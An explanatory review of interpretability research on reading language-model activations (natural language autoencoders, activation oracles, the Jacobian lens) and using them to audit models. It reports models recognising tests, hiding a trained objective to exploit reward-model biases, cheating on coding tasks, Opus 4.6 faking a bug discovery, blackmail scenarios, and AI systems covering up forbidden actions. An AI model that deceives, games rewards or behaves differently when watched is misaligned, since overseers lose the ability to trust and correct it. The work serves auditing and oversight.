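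He blames InceptionV1's architecture for its confusing last layer, where almost none of the neurons were easy to interpret. After architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn, he judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable, with the same training data and no increase in size. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

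For language models, his evidence is a preliminary audit of the openly available model Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures are neurons that started with one job and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

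The rise from 1.7% to 90% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata himself says the figure depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds to "iy" and "do it yourself" represents one thing if one considers its history, but two if one considers only its current inputs. Ameisen and colleagues had also compared neurons with transcoder features. The transcoders did substantially better on every measure they used, even though the comparison kept only the neurons' stronger activations, which are easier to interpret.

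But they also said that researchers could build useful attribution graphs from neurons, and later work supports this. *ADAG* describes neurons in its account of the Dallas circuit in Llama. If Cammarata is right, researchers could avoid the most awkward step in the Haiku study, which is drawing conclusions about the original model from a replacement model. They would still need to intervene on a neuron to show what it does, and to compare his 90% with the result for a random network, as they would for any other set of labels.

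### Self-explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a model's account of itself can help an observer predict what the model will do next, so such accounts can be useful despite the reply about carrying the 1.

They gave a model a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded its answer and explanation. Then they took a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two details, and asked a second model to predict the first one's answer. The second model made one prediction knowing only the original answer, and another after reading the explanation too. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

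(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A model's own explanation helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the model's explanation draws on information about the model that other models lack, rather than only stating sensible reasons that any model would share.

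Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. In the task of predicting people's incomes, changing a person's education made misleading explanations about 1.4 times as common, but changing sex, race or age did not make them more common, even though cases like the car dilemma look like concealed bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts.

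These results are compatible with the Haiku study because the two measure different things. An observer told that Haiku "carried the 1" could predict its answers to other sums very well, since column addition and Haiku's own method give the same results whenever both work. The explanation is wrong only about the intermediate steps. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict behaviour on related inputs, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg had insisted that usefulness cannot establish faithfulness. An explanation that predicts what a higher income would change may be enough for the refused loan applicant, but not for someone looking for a hidden motive that has yet to affect any answer.

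### Two laboratories change course

Neither kind of account was complete. Over the following year and a half, two of the laboratories that had invested most in interpreting networks narrowed their aims. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. They would judge progress by measurable results on current models.

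Nanda's reasons were partly about feasibility. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Simple methods had also proved more useful than expected. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it. In that work, steering a Claude Sonnet model by adding a chosen direction to its activations had worked better than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends starting with prompting, steering, probes or the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when these fail.

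One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would change. A team that demands measurable results within a few years may never start on such work.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its main aim had long been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

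Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than disappointment. People have relied on models' outputs and written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this is becoming less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators need to know what the model was responding to at that moment, and they can sometimes learn this without fully understanding how the model works.

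## Claude Opus 4.6's activations translated into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns a single activation into a few short passages of English. Reading these passages could save an investigator a lot of work in finding out what a model was responding to at one moment. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers had no right answers to train the NLA on. They instead trained it to write text from which a second network could rebuild the activation.

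### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, the target.

1. Researchers run the target on some text and record the residual stream at one token and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network. They scale this list of numbers to a length of 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes four or five short passages.
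3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads those passages and nothing else. It outputs a list of numbers as long as the original.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the two lists.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to good reconstructions.

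The researchers report the quality of the reconstructions as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from each activation to its reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance from each activation to the mean activation)

Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If it gets the second exactly right, the average error is 0.2 and the FVE is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Because the formula compares lists of numbers, an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

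The formula doesn't require readable English either. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text stayed garbled even as the FVE rose. They therefore gave both models a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The main training, which penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its initial style, raised it to 0.6–0.8.

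The two models might still have developed a private code hidden in the English text. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Three findings from the audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian, and to a user who was not a native English speaker, long before the model began its reply in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references started before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across the five such conversations they examined, each with a different reply language, the descriptions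 repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and almost never any other foreign language.

This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. The discovery is better evidence about where the behaviour came from than about the accuracy of any one description, since even a partly wrong description can lead an investigator to the right cause.

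In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which gave the user the false impression that the answer had come from the tool. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this account, because features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict without planning to deceive anyone.

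For the third finding, the researchers used the reconstructor to intervene on the model. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

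With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". A stricter test, which replaced the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not in Opus 4.6. The Haiku test used an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located rhyme planning. The activation at the line break therefore affects the rhyme, but in Opus 4.6 the plan may also lie in other layers or at other tokens.

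### Whether the model recognised a test

Developers test how a model behaves by placing it in invented situations. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the results may not apply to real use. Developers have mostly detected this awareness when the model mentioned it, but a model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 reads that an engineer called Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, the model did not blackmail him, and it never wrote in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. However, the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

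To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and ran the NLA on them. An automated grader checked whether each description referred to a test, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 97% of 186 descriptions. The team counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

The comparison set was 50 transcripts of real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, inside the company. The measure flagged 2 of them (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in any transcript. For some programming tasks, the descriptions included the benchmark's name.

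False alarms alone could produce a result near the 5% line. One flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, so a false-alarm rate of one per thousand descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. A result of 2 in 50 is also compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 14%. Changing the conditions and checking whether the measure changes accordingly is more informative.

The researchers tested the measure in two ways. First, they steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, using the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised the measure and steering away lowered it. Part of this effect may be unsurprising, because they added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads. Second, they had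 Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although several of the differences could have been due to chance.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in its text. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple reading of the text did. The model's remark about a test is a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it. But even the descriptions of tokens near the remark showed no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a result of 20% does not mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

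### A model trained with a hidden objective

Researchers rarely know in advance what a real model conceals, so they also used a model that others had built to conceal a known behavior. It was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose training texts included documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. Some of the biases were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as avoiding advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

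An automated investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. It succeeded if it showed that the model had learned of the biases as a documented phenomenon. With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, it sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. It would typically get the model to put chocolate in a recipe, run the NLA over the response and find a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help it. But when the investigator could search the texts that contained the made-up documents, searching worked well alone and the NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not noticeably increase the number of odd behaviours found.

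The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. An NLA trained just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned reward models, while one trained two thirds of the way through produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them. An auditor who had tried only the later layer could easily have missed that idea.

The NLA's information about the made-up documents could have come from the activation or from the NLA's own weights. The researchers did not train the NLA on those documents, but they built it from a copy of the model under investigation, whose weights already contained traces of them. The researchers interpret the result as training that draws out information stored in the model. Either source would show that the model had learned about the fictitious study, because the verbalizer's weights came from that model. But an auditor who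 wanted to claim that this information was active when the model chose the chocolate would need to show that the verbalizer had read it from the activation.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, false details stated as fact. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and even false claims were usually related to the subject. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and put little weight on any single detail.

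They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They had expected it to fall, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names.

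These percentages include claims that the text could not support, such as true statements about the model's internal processing, so they are not error rates for everything an NLA produces. The descriptions also contained enough correct information for another language model that read only a description to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Correct information can go unrewarded partly because of the scoring method. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, which average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbalizer gains no reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation, so ruling out some directions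 helps it remove the noise. Flow-NLA slowed the growth of confabulation and kept much of the gain in useful information, but it still rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, whether or not their claims are true.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a brief final stage of training in which a language model compared each description with the source text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they had applied the same reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged text, which is less likely to be wrong. Comparing descriptions with the source text can't verify claims about why the model did something, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

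### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Auditors most want such claims, but Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training does nothing to make them true. They imagine a two-part description of a state. The first part reports that the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", which identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild it. The second part says that the model is deciding to soften bad news, which describes what the state does. If someone deleted the second part, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit changed the reconstruction, so a false account that produced the same reconstruction would score just as well.

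They compare this to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to pick him out of a line-up but may reveal nothing about what he did that night. The Dallas experiment on Haiku did test what the hidden state did, by replacing "Texas" with "California".

Deleting claims had seemed to show that the reconstructor relies more on true claims than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that every claim in that test was about the input text, so the test only compared better and worse ways of identifying the state. False claims related to the subject also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones did. We would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the activation and true claims are the closest on average.

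*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the reconstruction score cannot rule out misleading descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "rewarded" and "punished" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reconstructing the activations. The reconstructions and the score would stay the same, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them. The evidence against such a crude swap comes from the warm start and the paraphrasing tests, which make it unlikely in practice.

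The steering results are the best evidence against Šekrst and Geld. In the strongest, a prompt asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead, then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might merely have made that word more likely. The edit in this experiment contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, but the model's choices still changed as one would expect from the edited description. The experiment is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour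 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show that the words correspond to states that affect the output. But they point out that the evidence came from the old intervention test, in which the researchers steered the model and watched its answers, and not from the reconstruction score. They also think the result leaves open what kind of states these are. Adding the difference may work much like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers are penalized, so the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

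They raise the same doubt about evaluation awareness. The manipulations all show that some state distinguishes tests from real use. But a state that represented artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would also weaken as the prompts became more realistic. The descriptions suggest that the model recognises it is being tested, but this remains unconfirmed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using NLAs to generate hypotheses and confirming each one by other means, as they did with the training data and the attribution graph. They never treated the score as proof. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works for ordinary behaviour but fails for strategic deception and hidden objectives, because there is nothing to check an explanation against when a model is in real use. That overstates the problem, because their own remedy provides a check. Auditors who control a model's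 activations can edit the part of a description that concerns a state's role, steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as predicted. If they steered a model away from evaluation awareness and it started to misbehave, they would have learned something important, whether or not the state counted as a belief. They would still lack an independent record of the cause, such as the faulty training examples.

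Other experiments support the distinction between identification and description. Denamganaï took about 95 conversations with each of two open models and wrote short true accounts of them, along with false versions that changed one or two claims. A language model then tried to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. The baseline was its performance when given a description of some other conversation. The score was the improvement over that baseline, as a fraction of the improvement needed for a perfect result.

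| What the judge read | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% | about 25% |
| The conversation itself | 92–100% | 92–100% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors using the descriptions or activations scored between 58% and 74% when they only had to identify which conversation an account belonged to. The descriptions were good enough for this task, but not for determining what had happened in the conversation.

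Anyone with the transcript can settle that, so Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't reveal. Denamganaï ran the model without the hint to find out whether it had. A linear probe could recover this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them learned little about whether it had caused the answer.

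Bazzani and Mossing also found little progress on a similar task, showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their NLAs stopped improving at it after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that point, descriptions of how the model solved mathematics problems became less informative, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the verbalizer drops information useful to an auditor when other information helps the reconstructor more. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) used a different method and found that better reconstruction of activations did not necessarily mean better reconstruction of behaviour.

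To help predict behaviour, a readout must also allow better predictions than the transcript alone. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave an automated predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools, including NLAs, did not improve on predictions from the transcript alone. The experiment did not test steering or other interventions, which Šekrst and Geld recommend.

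### Reading the activation or guessing

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, and an activation often contains enough information to reconstruct much of the text that produced it. The verbalizer could therefore produce a correct description by reconstructing the text and inferring a plausible description from it, without revealing anything about how the target model processed the text.

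Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this can happen with two older tools. One, a decoder of the kind introduced in *LatentQA*, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a copy of the target model, which gets no further training. The researchers used a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, to compare both tools with an ordinary model that was given the original text but no activations.

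| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 64% | 68% |
| LatentQA decoder | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |

Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a tool has learned anything about the target. In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts about invented people, such as their favourite food and sport. Neither tool recovered any of the facts with unusual invented attributes. They then trained only the verbalizer on the facts. Between 12% and 45% of the LatentQA decoder's answers matched facts the target had never been trained on, so those answers came from the decoder's own training.

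They did not test NLAs, but later experiments show that NLAs do read something from the activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four open models, each copy trained further to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave every copy the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied an NLA trained on the original model. At the prompt tokens, the descriptions included the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The prompts were identical and the verbalizer had no training on the secret words, so neither the text nor the verbalizer's training can explain why the descriptions differed.

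In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer activations that no text had produced. They made these by adding and subtracting the activations of single words, as in king − man + woman. At the most informative position, the expected word ("queen" in this example) appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The expected word usually appeared even when descriptions of the third word ("woman") alone had never included it.

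An activation can also reveal things that the target cannot report from the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blogger, the period of a book excerpt and the native language of an essayist. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. This advantage may not last as models improve, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

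### Activation oracles and their blind spots

An auditor can ask an activation oracle about a topic instead of waiting for an NLA to mention it. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model trained to answer questions about the target's activations, a development of the LatentQA approach. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four oracles on models that hid one of 20 secret words. The oracles received no text from the target, and all four were more accurate than the one in 20 expected from guessing.

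But a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names. The researchers therefore trust unprompted descriptions more. If an NLA mentions Russian before anyone has asked about languages, no question can have suggested it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, in which researchers ask whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", ask again with the two options reversed, and average the results. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still describes oracles as hard to evaluate, mainly because researchers have to rule out that an oracle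 is reconstructing the text.

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will audit can make it less accurate. They trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word, without telling the oracles what it was. For the models trained only to hide a word while giving helpful clues, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

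Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them and training had suppressed the answer. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test NLAs, and the NLA built from the model with the hidden objective did mention that objective. But auditors often have to build their reader from the model they suspect, and if that reader reveals nothing, this is weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective or knowledge.

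## Reading the words a model is poised to say

NLAs and activation oracles use a second trained network to write their readouts, and that network can add details of its own. The logit lens, an older method, uses only the model's own last step, which scores every possible next token. It applies that step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

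This works fairly well near the end of the network, because the last few layers don't change the stream much. In early layers the list is often meaningless, because a model can use different directions for the same concept at different layers. The direction for "bird" at layer 10 may differ from the one that the final step reads as "bird", with the layers in between converting one into the other. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) therefore estimates the average effect of those layers on an activation. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, applies this estimate before the word-scoring step.

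### From small changes to a list of words

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer's stream changes when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed such tables for 1,000 texts similar to those used in training, then averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The term h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t. The average covers all the texts, every token t, and every token t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words the model might produce much later. To read an activation h_ℓ, the lens computes

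lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U contains the weights of its word-scoring step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the final step scores "fish" by the first and "bird" by the second. Raising the first number at layer 10 by 1 changes the final stream by (0.5, 0.9) in one text and by (−0.5, 0.7) in another, an average of (0, 0.8). For the activation (2, 0), the logit lens scores "fish" at 2 and "bird" at 0. If we ignore the rescaling, the J-lens scores "fish" at 0 and "bird" at 1.6, so it ranks "bird" first.

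Averaging cancelled out the effects on "fish" because they were peculiar to each text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the model's representation of "spider" raises the score for "8". In other texts the same change would favour other words, but averaged over many texts it makes "spider" itself more likely. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the averaging the conceptual heart of the method, because it separates what the model is ready to report from what affects the output only in a particular context.

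At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called its J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the set of activations you can get by adding together a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

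An average over 1,000 texts cannot show whether a word on the list affects a particular answer, so Gurnee and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how strongly the activation pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors and swapped the two amounts at every token, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6.

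They repeated the test on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the new step became the model's top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the swap did not change the answer directly through a trace of "8" in the "spider" vector, since both kinds of swap should then have worked at the same layers.

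Another experiment tested how much the choice of vectors mattered. For 90 questions, the researchers found a representation of the intermediate step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Only about 10–15% of its variance lay in the J-space. They exchanged the part inside the J-space and the part outside it separately.

| What they exchanged | Answer changed to match |
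|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| The part of the representation inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small part inside the J-space therefore had most of the effect. The larger part outside it worked mainly by changing the J-space at later layers.

The exchanges were less reliable when Gurnee and colleagues tried the same one on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" gave the right capital, language and continent for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had barely registered in the lens before the exchange. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers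 outside the J-space or represents them by directions that don't match the vectors for single number words.

### Removing the whole set

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for any of the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. With the widest band, Sonnet's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. On ordinary text, the most likely next token usually stayed the same.

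Across 14 tasks, the model judged sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became much worse, well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped far less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could refer back to the intermediate results it had written.

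Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space. The paper's results are less clear-cut, because performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, also fell well below Haiku's. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

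### Warning words in alignment tests

The researchers then applied the lens to Anthropic's blackmail test, this time with Sonnet 4.5. Before the model began its reply, the lens listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet Sonnet did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The words show that it had registered the opportunity and the threat, but we cannot tell from a list of words whether a model is planning blackmail or recognising a temptation to commit it.

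The lens had also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, a sign of evaluation awareness, so Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 28 such words and word fragments and ran the scenario again. Sonnet called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), a tendency that its normal behaviour had hidden. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

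Another example comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. After failing to find a bug in a large program, Opus decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The words "panic" and "fake" appeared in the lens as it made that decision. *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026) quotes the model's written reasoning, in which Opus openly stated its plan to pretend, so anyone reading that reasoning would have caught the deception without a lens.

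A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks is a better test, because its output often looked normal. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and made each reply begin with "I". At that token, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent in the lens, but essentially none of them appeared for a comparison model. The words were already present after the first stage of training, which used documents describing ways to cheat, and before reinforcement learning on real tasks. They may therefore partly reflect the content of those documents.

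The lens also showed a sign of the hidden objective in a model that, like the one in the NLA study, was trained to secretly exploit reward-model biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in the comparison model, and the logit lens didn't show them. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't know the objective would have had to notice them among words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

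### What a clean readout leaves out

An auditor who finds no such words needs to know how much of the model the lens covers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much more of the activation variance the active J-lens vectors explained than the same number of random directions would. The difference was at most 10% of the variance at every layer. But in the exchange experiments, a small share of the variance had most of the effect, and much of what lies outside the J-space seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, so the result does not mean that 90% of the model's reasoning is hidden.

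A model can use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet eleven passages broken into lines of similar length. When Sonnet continued a passage, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires tracking their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared when they asked it how long the lines were. Swapping the model's representations of numbers in the forties for those in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

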